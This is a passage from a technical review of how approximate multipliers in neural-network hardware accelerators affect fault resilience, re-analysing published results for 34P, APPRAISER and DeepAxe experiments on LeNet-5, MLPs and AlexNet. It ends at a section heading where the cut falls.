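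Bias may also explain the failure of 1L2J. A signed multiplier that ignored the lowest bit of both inputs would have the same mean absolute error (0.081%) and worst-case error (0.39%) as 1L2J. Ignoring that bit lowers every odd weight by one, so 5 becomes 4 and −5 becomes −6. With an activation of 40, each odd weight then makes the product 40 too small. Over all possible inputs, negative activations cancel this effect on average, but in a real layer after ReLU, the stored activations mostly have the same sign, so the errors add up. Ordinary quantization avoids this by rounding to the nearest step. This explanation is an inference from the published error figures, because Ahmadilivani and colleagues do not report the direction of the errors.

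Later layers don't necessarily remove a bias. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's results with constants fixed after training. *An Architectural Error Metric for CNN-Oriented Approximate Multipliers* (2024) shows that this step multiplies an incoming error by a constant. Where a ResNet adds the outputs of two branches, their average errors also add.

A designer can remove much of the bias, though. Armeniakos and colleagues describe a method that calculates the average error for each weight and adds a correction to the neuron's constant b. This needs no extra hardware and leaves only the variance. It helps explain why they rank variance and root-mean-square error as the most important measures in their survey, while Alahakoon and colleagues emphasise bias. Bias can do the most harm in long sums, but it is easier to correct than variance.

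Random errors matter less in layers with many input channels, because a sum of many products can grow faster than the errors in it. *The Effects of Approximate Multiplication on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) finds that approximate multiplication suits these layers, but concludes that the additions must stay accurate. Products with zero must also be exact, because ReLU produces many zeros and even a small error in 0 × w would recur throughout the network.

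### How approximation errors differ from faults

An approximate multiplier makes small errors very often. The 1KVP multiplier gives a wrong product for 74.8% of input pairs, but it is never wrong by more than about 138. If all input pairs were equally common, LeNet-5 would get about 300,000 wrong products per image. By contrast, one flipped weight bit in the 28 × 28 array described earlier affects at most 28 products. If the flipped bit is the top bit and the activation is 127, each of those products is wrong by 16,256.

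Approximation errors are also predictable. The same two inputs always give the same wrong product, so designers can adapt the network before deployment. *ALWANN* (Mrazek, Vasicek and colleagues, 2019) replaces each weight with the value that gives the smallest total error over all possible activations. With this adjustment and a suitable choice of multiplier for each layer, ResNet-50 used 30% less energy for the multiplications in its convolutional layers and lost 0.6% accuracy. Retraining can recover more accuracy. Armeniakos and colleagues cite a digit classifier that fell to almost 10% accuracy with approximate multipliers and recovered to over 90% after five passes through the training data.

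Neither method can prepare a network for a particle strike at an unknown place and time. A stuck bit is an intermediate case because it recurs in the same circuit but is unplanned.

### Approximation errors as a substitute for faults

*APPRAISER* (2023) describes a way to test a network's fault resiliency without injecting any faults. Conventional injection on an FPGA interrupts the network for every fault, which makes large campaigns slow. APPRAISER works as follows:

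1. Run the network with exact multipliers and store each layer's outputs.
2. Choose one layer to treat as faulty, and a fault rate to imitate.
3. Run that layer with approximate multipliers and the later layers with exact ones.
4. Compare the outputs with the stored ones and record the drop in accuracy.

Approximate multipliers mostly cause errors in the low bits of a result, while faults can affect any bit. The method therefore adds a "bit suppressor", a circuit that makes errors in the higher bits more likely.

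Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested the 1L2N approximate multiplier on a small network that distinguishes animals from humans with 93.34% accuracy. For comparison, they used conventional injection to corrupt 10% of the output bits of the first convolutional layer.

| Source of errors in the first layer | Bits changed in the second convolutional layer | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | 16.76% | 16.73 points |
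| Approximate multiplier | 16.80% | 9.33 points |
| Bit suppressor | 16.83% | 24.73 points |
| Both together | 16.77% | 18.33 points |

The combination came within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy measured with injected faults, or about seven of the 450 test images. It also identified all 50 neurons in the second convolutional layer that fault injection had marked as critical, plus three others. But the number of changed bits is a poor check on the method, because it was almost the same in all four cases while the accuracy drop varied from 9 to 25 points.

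Conventional injection took about 650 seconds and APPRAISER took 0.12 seconds, over 5,000 times faster. Much of the speedup comes from replacing repeated random injections with a single run. That run has one fixed pattern of errors, so it can't show how much the damage varies from fault to fault or reveal a rare fault that causes most of the harm.

The substitution assumes that approximation errors resemble the faults in size, number and position. The test makes a match easier by corrupting a tenth of a layer's output bits at once, which is very different from a single particle strike. Even at that rate, neither the multiplier nor the bit suppressor was accurate on its own. Matching one fault rate in one layer of one small network doesn't show that the combination would work elsewhere. Checking it on a new network would require some of the fault injection that the method is meant to avoid.

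## How an approximate multiplier can hide a fault

A multiplier hides a fault in one of its inputs if the corrupted input gives the same product as the correct one. With an exact multiplier, this happens only when the other input is zero. An approximate multiplier can hide more faults because it may give the same product for different weights.

### One weight, two flips

The simplest multiplier of this kind ignores the three lowest bits of the weight, so it treats every weight from 40 to 47 as 40. Suppose the activation is 100 and the weight is 45:

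| Weight that reaches the multiplier | Bits | Exact product | Product without the three lowest weight bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (no fault) | 00101101 | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| 41 (bit 2 flipped) | 00101001 | 4,100 | 4,000 |
| 109 (bit 6 flipped) | 01101101 | 10,900 | 10,400 |

Flipping bit 2 lowers the exact product by 400 but leaves the truncated one unchanged. Flipping bit 6 raises both products by 6,400. With other weights too, the multiplier hides every flip in bits 0 to 2 but gives no protection against flips in bits 3 to 7, which do the most damage.

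Even without a fault, the truncated product is 500 too small, which is more than the error of 400 that truncation hides. Averaged over all weights, ignoring three bits makes a product wrong by 3.5 times the activation, while a flip in one of those bits would change it by only 2.3 times. Truncation changes most products and flips are rare, but fault vulnerability counts only the errors from flips. A network that tolerates the truncation error, however, would probably also have tolerated most of the flips that the multiplier hides.

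EvoApproxLib lists an extreme case, an 8-bit multiplier called TD3 with zero area, zero power and a relative error of 100%. These figures match a circuit that always returns zero. A network built with it would mask every fault in its weights, so its fault vulnerability would be zero, but it would also give the same answer for every image.

A small change in the design can make a multiplier amplify faults. Suppose it rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 8 instead of always rounding down. The weight 45 then becomes 48, and multiplying it by 100 gives 4,800, which is closer to the correct 4,500. If bit 2 flips, 45 becomes 41, which rounds to 40, and the product drops to 4,000. The flip changes the product by 800, compared with 400 in an exact multiplier. Every flip in bit 2 has its effect doubled in this way, while flips in bits 0 and 1 still have no effect.

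Ignoring part of the weight can't protect against faults in the multiplier's output bits. *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators* covers faults of this kind.

### Five multipliers in one array

Pappalardo and colleagues reported an eightfold cut in critical faults in an experiment that compared five approximate multipliers with exact arithmetic. They ran LeNet-5 on their 28 × 28 array without retraining the network for any of the approximate multipliers.

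All five multipliers are signed 12-bit designs from EvoApproxLib. The library had no 8-bit multiplier for a signed weight and an unsigned activation, so the researchers extended their 8-bit values to 12 bits. This makes the approximation much coarser than one would expect from the library's figures. An error of 12 is negligible next to the largest 12-bit products, but as a share of the output range, it is 256 times larger at 8 bits than at 12. The mean absolute error (MAE) rises from 0.032% to 0.785% for the multiplier called 34P and from 0.19% to 6.08% for 2TE.

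The researchers injected faults into the weight inputs using a method from *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues, 2023). The method simulates one part of a layer at register-transfer level and computes the rest of the network in software. They estimated that 15,000 faults with 100 images each would take about 35 days with a conventional workflow, while their workflow took about three days, partly because it ran simulations in parallel.

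The results for all seven designs were as follows, with energy savings measured against exact 16-bit arithmetic:

| Arithmetic | MAE on 8-bit inputs | Energy saved | Fault-free accuracy | Masked faults | Tolerable faults | Critical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit exact | 0 | 0 | 99.07% | 47.58% | 29.18% | 23.24% |
| 8-bit exact | 0 | 50% | 99.05% | 64.65% | 23.01% | 12.34% |
| 8-bit, 2PT | 0.019% | 50.3% | 99.08% | 63.9% | 23.79% | 12.3% |
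| 8-bit, 2QH | 0.134% | 51.21% | 99.1% | 38.92% | 44.85% | 16.23% |
| 8-bit, 2R5 | 0.315% | 52% | 99.06% | 26.96% | 55.69% | 17.34% |
| 8-bit, 34P | 0.785% | 55% | 98.24% | 74.16% | 23.01% | 2.83% |
| 8-bit, 2TE | 6.08% | 55.6% | 9.8% | 3.94% | 27.5% | 68.76% |

The shorter integers account for a factor of 1.9 in the eightfold cut, and 34P accounts for a factor of 4.4. The shorter integers also provide nearly all the energy saving, since 34P uses only 10% less energy than exact 8-bit arithmetic.

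Critical faults don't fall steadily as the multipliers become less exact. 2QH and 2R5 match exact arithmetic in fault-free accuracy, but designs that use them have about a third more critical faults. An engineer who tested only accuracy and energy would prefer either of them to the exact multiplier and miss this increase.

### The variance maps

To find out why 34P did so well, Pappalardo and colleagues measured how strongly each multiplier's output depends on the lowest bits of the weight. Their procedure was:

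1. Fix the activation and the upper bits of the weight.
2. Run through every combination of the lowest n bits of the weight and record the products.
3. Calculate the variance of those products.
4. Repeat for every activation and every setting of the upper bits, and plot the results as a coloured map.

There is one map for each n from 1 to 8. The map for n = 3 has 8,192 points, each based on eight products.

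In the worked example, fixing the activation at 100 and the upper weight bits at 00101 leaves 40 to 47 as the possible weights. An exact multiplier returns 4,000, 4,100 and so on up to 4,700, which have a variance of 52,500. A multiplier that ignores the weight's three lowest bits returns 4,000 every time, so the variance is zero.

The 34P multiplier had zero variance when the lowest one, two or three weight bits varied, whatever the activation and the upper bits were, so it doesn't respond to those three bits. It also had the smallest overall variance of the five multipliers, and the researchers conclude that faults affect its output less.

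The maps are good evidence that 34P hides low-bit faults, but much weaker evidence about high-bit faults. Using the worked example's arithmetic, ignoring the lowest three bits reduces the variance by about 25% when four bits vary, but by only 0.1% when all eight do. A multiplier could have zero variance on the first three maps and still pass on the most harmful flips without weakening them.

34P probably ignores the lowest bits of the activation too. Bosio's *Reliable and Efficient hardware for Trustworthy and Sustainable Deep Neural Networks* shows the array's multiplier with one signed and one unsigned 8-bit input. Over those ranges, dropping the three lowest bits of both inputs would give a mean absolute error of about 0.8% and a worst-case error of 4.0%. The published figures for 34P are 0.785% and 3.92%. The mismatch in the worst case means the circuit can't work exactly this way, but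 it seems close.

### How much three ignored bits can explain

If the injected faults are spread evenly over the eight weight bits, 37.5% of them hit the three bits that 34P ignores. If those faults were as likely to be critical as the others, masking them all would reduce the share of critical faults from 12.34% to 7.7%. The measured share was 2.83%, so masking faults in these bits explains at most half of the reduction.

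The true contribution is probably much smaller, because faults in low bits do less harm. Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience-Performance Tradeoff Analysis of a Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, counted harmful faults by bit position in an 8-bit LeNet-5 on a 7 × 7 array of the same type. They found fewer harmful faults in the lower bits, and the worst weight bit was bit 6, just below the sign bit. If the number of critical faults were proportional to the size of the error, the three lowest bits would cause less than 3% of them. Masking those bits would then lower the share of critical faults by only about 0.3 percentage points.

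Low-bit faults would matter more if they were more frequent. *AFarePart* (2025), which describes a tool for dividing networks among small accelerators, calls them particularly common in low-power systems and warns that their effects accumulate. But a memory cell holding a low bit is no more likely to fail than one holding a high bit. Low-bit faults would dominate mainly in a design that protects the high bits better, and in that design the high-bit faults that 34P passes on would also be rarer.

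The share of masked faults fits the explanation better. 34P masked 9.51 percentage points more faults than the exact multiplier. That increase is expected if 34P hid every fault in the three lowest bits and the exact multiplier already masked about three quarters of them. Blank areas of the image, where the activation is zero, and rounding after the layer could easily have masked that many.

But faults in low bits should mostly have been tolerable already, so hiding them should have reduced the tolerable share. Instead, the tolerable share is 23.01% with both the exact multiplier and 34P, and the critical share fell by the whole 9.51 points. Pappalardo and colleagues don't comment on the match. 34P could have produced it by weakening faults of all sizes, so that as many moved from critical to tolerable as from tolerable to masked. Even then, agreement to the second decimal would be a coincidence.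 If the tolerable share with 34P were equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 26%, the chance of an exact match would be about one in 600.

The tolerable share for 34P could also be a copying mistake. The three shares for 34P add up to exactly 100%, so if this one is wrong, at least one of the others is too, possibly the 2.83%. (The shares for 2TE add up to 100.2%, so the table contains at least one small error.) Traiola and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, print the same figures in their survey, so their table can't serve as an independent check.

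If 34P did weaken larger faults, its treatment of activations could be the reason. Suppose a fault in the first layer changes one of its outputs from 80 to 83. In the next layer, a multiplier that ignores the three lowest activation bits treats both values as 80, and the error disappears. This could hide part of the damage from high weight bits if the damage had shrunk to a few steps by the next layer. The multiplier can also enlarge an error. It treats 79 as 72, so a change from 79 to 80 grows from one step to eight. The variance maps vary only the weight, so they don't test this explanation. A direct test would count critical faults separately for each weight bit with both multipliers. If 34P helped only by ignoring low weight bits, the counts for the upper five bits would stay the same.

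### Lost confidence and wrong digits

The 2023 study of array size also shows what most of the "critical" faults were. For exact 8-bit arithmetic on a 28 × 28 array, with faults in the weight inputs, Pappalardo and colleagues reported five outcomes:

| Outcome in the 2023 study | Share | Category in the 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Output unchanged | 64.65% | Masked |
| Same digit, higher confidence | 19.53% | Tolerable |
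| Same digit, confidence down by less than 5% | 3.48% | Tolerable |
| Same digit, confidence down by more than 5% | 12.19% | Critical |
| Different digit | 0.15% | Critical |

The two tolerable outcomes add up to 23.01% and the two critical ones to 12.34%, the same figures as for exact 8-bit arithmetic in the 2024 experiment. In 2023 the researchers injected 14,000 of 72,576 possible faults, or 19%, which is also the share they give in 2024. The later experiment therefore almost certainly reuses the earlier result as its 8-bit baseline.

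So only about one critical fault in 80 changed the predicted digit. The others left the prediction unchanged but lowered the network's confidence in it. The fourfold reduction must therefore come almost entirely from fewer faults that only lowered confidence. The 2024 table doesn't divide 34P's 2.83% into these two kinds of fault, so the number of changed digits could have gone down or up.

The number of faults that cause a large loss of confidence depends on how confident the network was beforehand. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and uses softmax to convert their scores to probabilities. If the winning score leads by 2, the network is 88% confident, and a fault that cuts the lead by 1 reduces that to 73%, which is critical. If the winning score leads by 6, the same fault reduces confidence from 99.8% to 99.3%, which is tolerable. An approximate multiplier that widened the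 gaps between scores would therefore make the network look more resilient even if it absorbed no errors. Comparing the fault-free confidence of the exact and approximate networks would show whether this happened with 34P.

If only the predicted digit matters, exact 8-bit arithmetic looks better than 34P even when faults occur. With one of these faults in every run, the exact design would still be about 98.9% accurate. 34P is 98.24% accurate without any faults, with 176 misread digits per 10,000 compared with 95 for the exact design. 34P could still be useful in a system that acts on the network's confidence, for example by sending doubtful digits to a person, or where a 10% energy saving is worth the extra mistakes.

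The 2023 study also covers only limited kinds of fault. Pappalardo and colleagues injected faults only into the first layer, forcing one bit to 0 or 1 for as long as the array was computing that layer. They describe such a fault as either temporary or a permanent defect in hardware that handles only the first layer. The 2024 paper describes its faults both as single bit flips and as bits forced to 0 or 1. These are different faults, because a forced bit can corrupt many of the weights that pass through, whereas a single flip would corrupt only one.

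The size of the array changed the masked share more than 34P did. The first layer produces six 28 × 28 grids of results, so on a 28 × 28 array each element computes one result per grid. A 7 × 7 array must process each grid in 16 tiles, and a faulty element damages all of them. On the smaller array, the masked share fell from 64.65% to 48.04%, and faults that would count as critical in 2024 rose from 12.34% to 17.5%. Large networks routinely reuse their arrays this way. The 34P result comes only from the most favourable of the three array sizes the group had studied.

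### Multipliers that expose more faults

2R5 and, to a lesser extent, 2QH mask far fewer faults than exact 8-bit arithmetic, but most of the newly exposed faults are tolerable. The way these multipliers handle zero could explain this. Most of a digit image is blank, so most activations in the first layer are zero, and an exact multiplier returns zero for them even when a fault changes the weight. If an approximate multiplier instead returns small non-zero values that depend on the weight, a fault changes results even in the blank areas. Those changes would be small but very common, which matches the results for 2R5. *The Effects of Approximate Multiplication on Convolutional Neural Networks* recommends exact products with zero to protect fault-free accuracy, and they may be just as important for hiding faults. Pappalardo and colleagues don't report what 2QH and 2R5 return for a zero activation,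 but anyone with the library's software models could check by multiplying zero by each of the 256 possible weights.

A multiplier that amplifies some flips, like the rounding one described earlier, could also raise the critical share. But amplification alone wouldn't explain such a large fall in masked faults, because it has no effect when the activation is zero.

The 68.76% critical faults with 2TE have a different meaning, because that network's accuracy was no better than guessing before any fault occurred. When the scores carry almost no information about the digit, a small disturbance can easily change which score is highest. The multiplier is wrong by 6% of the output range on average and by 24% at worst. The low accuracy may come from bias, which Alahakoon and colleagues emphasise, but the published error figures for 2TE don't show whether its errors tend to be in one direction. Using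 a 12-bit circuit for 8-bit numbers also contributed, because it made the average error 32 times larger as a share of the output range.

LeNet-5 was also an easy test for 34P. In the ResNet-8 tests by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, all six multipliers with a mean absolute error above 0.08% lowered accuracy, by 5 to 75 points. The mean error of 34P is almost ten times that 0.08% level. 34P might still do better than we would expect from its mean error, but its masked faults could count as a benefit only after a test on a harder task showed that the network still works.

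## Approximating a network layer by layer: the trend, its exceptions and a measurement effect

The 34P experiment used one type of multiplier at a time throughout the network. The DeepAxe tool can instead approximate some layers and leave the rest exact. Taheri and colleagues used it to compare hundreds of partly approximated networks and found that fault vulnerability generally falls as approximation increases. Part of this fall is a measurement effect, because they measure vulnerability as the drop from fault-free accuracy, which approximation has already lowered.

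### 879 approximate designs

Taheri and colleagues quantized three networks to 8-bit integers. LeNet-5 and a three-layer perceptron (MLP), a network made only of fully connected layers, classify handwritten digits. AlexNet classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The approximate multipliers were 1KV8, 1KV9 and 1KVP, in order of increasing average error.

Each design used one of these multipliers in some layers and exact multipliers in the others, and the researchers tried every choice of layers. The MLP has three layers that multiply, so there are seven ways to approximate at least one of them. LeNet-5 has five such layers, which gives 31 ways, and AlexNet has eight, which gives 255. Across the three multipliers, that makes 879 approximate designs.

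Each run injected one random activation flip. There were 600 runs per design for the MLP, 800 for LeNet-5 and 1,000 for AlexNet, for a total of about 850,000.

AlexNet's test set was probably small. The network's fault-free accuracy and all twelve of its published approximation losses are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 images, where each image changes the accuracy by half a point. Rounding could also produce this pattern, but classifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in every AlexNet run would have taken 7.65 billion classifications.

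### The trend

The published results cover 22 of the 879 designs. The table lists the ten for the digit networks, which were 80.4% (MLP) and 85.8% (LeNet-5) accurate with exact multipliers. Its accuracies are these baselines minus the losses that Taheri and colleagues report.

| Network | Multiplier | Approximated layers | Fault-free accuracy | Fault vulnerability | Accuracy under faults (calculated) |
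|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer MLP | 1KV8 | 3 | 80.1% | 14.72 points | 65.4% |
| 3-layer MLP | 1KV9 | 1 | 80.0% | 14.03 points | 66.0% |
| 3-layer MLP | 1KV9 | 1, 3 | 78.9% | 12.78 points | 66.1% |
| 3-layer MLP | 1KVP | 1, 3 | 77.9% | 11.62 points | 66.3% |
| 3-layer MLP | 1KVP | All | 74.6% | 7.62 points | 67.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1KV8 | 2–5 | 85.1% | 13.23 points | 71.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 1KV9 | 2, 3, 5 | 84.8% | 13.66 points | 71.1% |
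| LeNet-5 | 1KV9 | 2–5 | 84.1% | 12.70 points | 71.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 1KVP | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 77.0% | 4.67 points | 72.3% |
| LeNet-5 | 1KVP | All | 75.2% | 2.82 points | 72.4% |

In LeNet-5, vulnerability drops from 13.23 points with the finest multiplier in four layers to 2.82 points with the coarsest in all five. Across the 22 designs, using the same multiplier in more layers never raised vulnerability. In all seven sets of layers that were tested with more than one multiplier, the coarser multiplier gave the lower vulnerability.

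However, Taheri and colleagues took the 22 designs from charts of the best compromises between circuit size and accuracy loss, so they are not a random sample. They also warn that several configurations break the trend. Those exceptions must be among the designs missing from this table or in a second experiment, which approximated whole networks.

### Where the coarser multiplier does worse

The second experiment used the same multiplier in every layer of MLPs with seven, five and three layers. With exact multipliers, the MLPs' accuracies were 98.8%, 86.3% and 80.4%, respectively.

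| Network | Multiplier | Approximation loss | Fault vulnerability | Accuracy under faults (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-layer MLP | 1KV8 | 0.2 points | 2.45 points | 96.2% |
| 7-layer MLP | 1KV9 | 1.4 points | 1.03 points | 96.4% |
| 7-layer MLP | 1KVP | 0.9 points | 1.33 points | 96.6% |
| 5-layer MLP | 1KV8 | 0.0 points | 3.33 points | 83.0% |
| 5-layer MLP | 1KV9 | 1.9 points | 2.12 points | 82.3% |
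| 5-layer MLP | 1KVP | 3.1 points | 3.84 points | 79.4% |
| 3-layer MLP | 1KV8 | 0.4 points | 14.14 points | 65.9% |
| 3-layer MLP | 1KV9 | 4.6 points | 7.62 points | 68.2% |
| 3-layer MLP | 1KVP | 5.8 points | 9.54 points | 65.1% |

Switching from 1KV8 to 1KV9 lowers vulnerability in all three networks. Switching from 1KV9 to 1KVP, whose average error is eight times as large, raises it in all three. In the five-layer network, vulnerability is higher with 1KVP than with 1KV8.

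The two tables give different vulnerabilities for the three-layer MLP with 1KVP in every layer, 7.62 points in the first and 9.54 in the second, although both give the same approximation loss. The second table also lists 7.62 for 1KV9, so someone probably copied a number into the wrong row. Taheri's 2025 thesis repeats both figures without comment, and Taheri and colleagues never posted a revised preprint.

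The three-layer network is an exception if the mistake is in the first table. If instead the values for 1KV9 and 1KVP are swapped in the second table, vulnerability falls steadily from 14.14 to 9.54 to 7.62 and there is no exception. The paper's discussion recommends 1KV9 as the most resilient choice for this network, which supports the second table as printed. But swapping the values would put accuracy under faults at 66.3% and 67.0%, closer to that of the network's other designs than the printed values are.

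Sampling error could also account for some of the reversals. An average over random faults is least certain when each fault either does nothing or reduces the network to guessing. In that worst case, with 600 independent faults per design, the 95% margins on the difference between 1KV9 and 1KVP would be about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.5 points for the seven-, five- and three-layer networks. The measured differences are 0.30, 1.72 and 1.92 points, so only the five-layer difference exceeds its margin, and it does so narrowly. The margins would be narrower if DeepAxe injected the same faults into both designs.

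Taheri and colleagues considered 600 faults enough because the average accuracy was then within 0.1% of the result from a full-sized sample. But they were looking for a smaller number that met this condition, and a running average can come close to the right value by luck. The same number of faults may give a less accurate estimate for another design.

There is also little reason to expect a steady trend across these three multipliers, because 1KVP does not seem to be a stronger version of 1KV9. The worst-case error and error probability of 1KV8 match those of a multiplier that drops the two rightmost columns of partial products, and those of 1KV9 match a multiplier that drops three. Dropping columns always makes the product too small, so the errors add up. 1KVP doesn't match a multiplier that drops more columns. Dropping four would already give a wrong product for 81% of input pairs. 1KVP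 does so for only 74.8%, but its worst-case error is almost three times as large.

If 1KVP's errors have random signs and partly cancel, they would typically total about 700 over 400 products, compared with about 1,700 for 1KV9. That could explain why the seven-layer network lost less accuracy with 1KVP than with 1KV9. It doesn't explain why the two shallower networks lost more with 1KVP. Alahakoon and colleagues note that nobody had formally explained why some approximate multipliers preserve accuracy and others don't, and there is even less theory about how they behave under faults.

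### Less vulnerable but no more accurate

In the first table, the MLP's accuracy under faults stays between 65.4% and 67.0%, and LeNet-5's between 71.1% and 72.4%. LeNet-5's vulnerability drops by more than 10 points, but its accuracy under faults rises by only half a point. Almost all of the drop in vulnerability comes from the network being less accurate before any fault occurs.

AlexNet, which was 78.5% accurate with exact multipliers, does worse. Its accuracy under faults falls from 65.9% in the least approximated design to about 50% in two of the most heavily approximated ones. The least vulnerable design uses 1KVP in four layers and has a vulnerability of 9.12 points. Its accuracy without faults is 62.5%, lower than the 65.9% that the least approximated design achieves with a fault in every run.

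A simple model shows how much of AlexNet's trend could come from the lower starting point. Suppose a share q of faults reduces accuracy from its fault-free value a to the level of guessing, c, and the other faults do nothing. Then

accuracy under faults = (1 − q)a + qc

fault vulnerability = q(a − c)

Some faults act roughly like this. If a flip in the top bit of an output neuron makes that neuron's score the highest for nearly every image, the network almost always gives the same answer and is right about 10% of the time. If approximation lowers a but leaves q unchanged, vulnerability falls in proportion to a − c, even though the multipliers mask no faults.

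AlexNet has ten output classes, so c is 10%. The least approximated design, which uses 1KV8 only in the last layer, has a fault-free accuracy of 78.5% and a vulnerability of 12.64 points. This gives q = 12.64 / (78.5 − 10), or 18.5%. The last column of the table applies this q to the other eleven designs.

| Multiplier | Approximated layers | Fault-free accuracy | Accuracy under faults (calculated) | Measured vulnerability | Predicted vulnerability |
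|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1KV8 | 8 | 78.5% | 65.9% | 12.64 | Used to set q |
| 1KVP | 8 | 76.5% | 65.4% | 11.10 | 12.3 |
| 1KV8 | 3, 4, 6 | 76.0% | 63.9% | 12.15 | 12.2 |
| 1KV9 | 8 | 75.5% | 62.9% | 12.60 | 12.1 |
| 1KV8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 75.0% | 63.0% | 12.00 | 12.0 |
| 1KV8 | 2–7 | 74.0% | 62.0% | 12.00 | 11.8 |
| 1KV8 | 2–8 | 72.5% | 60.8% | 11.70 | 11.5 |
| 1KV8 | 1–7 | 72.0% | 61.1% | 10.90 | 11.4 |
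| 1KVP | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 62.5% | 53.4% | 9.12 | 9.7 |
| 1KVP | 3, 4, 6 | 61.5% | 51.1% | 10.41 | 9.5 |
| 1KV9 | 2–7 | 61.0% | 49.2% | 11.80 | 9.4 |
| 1KV9 | 2–8 | 60.0% | 50.4% | 9.58 | 9.2 |

The model's predictions are off by 0.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points if vulnerability is assumed to stay at 12.64 points throughout. For the two designs with the lowest measured vulnerability, the model predicts 9.7 and 9.2 points, and the measured values are 9.12 and 9.58, so the lower starting point is enough to explain their apparent gain in resiliency. The model's largest error is for the design with 1KV9 in layers 2 to 7. Its measured vulnerability is 2.4 points higher than predicted, so by this standard approximation made that network more sensitive to faults.

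The formula would fit equally well if some faults were disastrous and the rest harmless, or if every fault removed 18.5% of the accuracy above guessing. Telling these cases apart would require the accuracy after each individual fault, but the published tables contain only averages.

Experiments on another network show that the damage can be very uneven. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped one bit position at a time in the activations of a ResNet-8 layer, with 65,536 injections per position. The same flip barely affected accuracy when the activation was in some ranges and reduced it sharply in others. They used 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the contrast is probably weaker with 8-bit integers, where the size of the error doesn't depend on the original value. Still, approximate multipliers shift a network's activations, so q may not stay exactly the same from one design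 to the next.

### Images that approximation has already lost

The same model fails for the digit networks. With q set from the LeNet-5 design that uses 1KV8, it predicts about 11.5 points for full approximation with 1KVP, but the measured value is 2.82. For the three-layer MLP, it predicts 13.6 points, compared with 7.62 or 9.54, depending on the table. The lower starting point explains only about a sixth of LeNet-5's improvement.

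One possibility is that approximation and faults cause errors on the same images. Suppose a network classifies 86 of 100 images correctly, and every fault makes it misclassify the same 14 of those 86. Its vulnerability is 14 points. An approximate multiplier then makes the network misclassify ten of those 14 images even without a fault. Fault-free accuracy falls to 76%, a fault can cause only four more errors, and vulnerability drops to 4 points. Accuracy under faults is 72% in both cases, much as in the LeNet-5 results.

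Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, measured the vulnerability of individual inputs. When they flipped random bits in the image or in the layers of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, some images were very sensitive and others had a vulnerability close to zero. They gave sensitive inputs and layers stronger protection, which cut the computing overhead by an average of 42% compared with fixed protection.

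Compression also tends to affect difficult images first. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 models for each setting and looked for images whose most common classification changed after pruning, which removes weights. Uncompressed CIFAR-10 models classified 43.6% of these images correctly, compared with 94.9% of the whole test set. The images were often hard for people too, for instance because they showed several objects or had a wrong label.

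Their evidence for quantization is weaker. On ImageNet, 8-bit integers changed the most common answer for 2,093 images, but 16-bit floating point, which hardly alters the arithmetic, changed it for 2,019. Most of those changes probably come from random differences between trained models. Neither study used approximate multipliers or checked whether faults would have caused errors on the same images as compression did.

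Lost images can't easily account for all of LeNet-5's improvement either. Between the design with 1KV8 and full approximation with 1KVP, fault-free accuracy falls by 9.9 points and vulnerability by 10.4. If approximation only removed images and left the network's behaviour on the others unchanged, vulnerability could fall by at most 9.9 points, and only if every fault caused an error on every lost image. Those faults include flips in the lowest bit, which change an activation by a single step. If the lost images failed under every flip in the top four bits but no others, they would fail under half the faults, and losing them would lower vulnerability by about 5 points, about half the measured improvement.

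This limit is not strict, because approximation can correct the network's answers on some images while losing others, and a fault can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If both happened often enough, lost images could explain more of the gain, but there is no evidence that either did.

The explanation also fails in the other two kinds of network. In the five-layer MLP, 1KVP reduced fault-free accuracy by 3.1 points, yet vulnerability was slightly higher than with 1KV8. In AlexNet, approximation reduced fault-free accuracy by up to 18.5 points, while an average fault reduced the least approximated design's accuracy by only 12.64 points. Approximation also reduced AlexNet's accuracy under faults by about 15 points, so it must have caused errors on many images that the network would usually have classified correctly despite a fault.

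### How much the multipliers could have absorbed

The remaining explanation is real masking, in which the approximate multipliers hide part of a fault's effect. Their published worst-case errors limit how much of it a single multiplication can hide. The products computed with the correct and the corrupted activation can each be wrong by at most the worst-case error, so the difference between them can shrink by at most twice that error.

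The limit is about 275 for 1KVP, 34 for 1KV9 and 10 for 1KV8. Suppose a flip in the top bit changes an activation by 128 steps and the weight is 40. The product then changes by 5,120 in an exact multiplier and by at least 4,845, or 95% as much, in 1KVP. A flip in bit 2 changes the exact product by only 160, so 1KVP might cancel the change completely or enlarge it.

Direct masking is therefore a poor explanation for the drop in the three-layer MLP's vulnerability from 14.14 points with 1KV8 to 7.62 with 1KV9. An error of 34 in a product is smaller than the change caused by flipping the lowest activation bit when the weight is 40. For masking to explain the drop, flips this small would have to cause nearly half the damage in the network.

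1KVP has more opportunity to mask errors in later layers, where a fault's effect may have spread into small changes in many activations. For example, changing an activation by three steps changes its product with a weight of 40 by only 120. This fits the LeNet-5 results, where the lowest vulnerabilities come from designs with 1KVP in four or five layers. But a multiplier like this can also amplify small changes, which might be why 1KVP raised vulnerability in the five-layer MLP.

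Two AlexNet designs use 1KV8 in layers 2 to 7, and one of them also uses it in layer 1. Layer 1 multiplies weights by image pixels, and DeepAxe injects faults only into neuron outputs, so the multipliers in that layer never receive a corrupted number and cannot mask faults directly. Approximating layer 1 nevertheless lowered vulnerability from 12.00 to 10.90 points. The lower starting point accounts for about a third of the difference, and sampling error could account for the rest.

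Approximation could also change the gap between the two highest class scores. If full approximation widened that gap on the images that LeNet-5 still classified correctly, fewer faults would change the predicted class, even without any masking. Measuring the gap in each design without faults would test this.

### Unusually fragile networks

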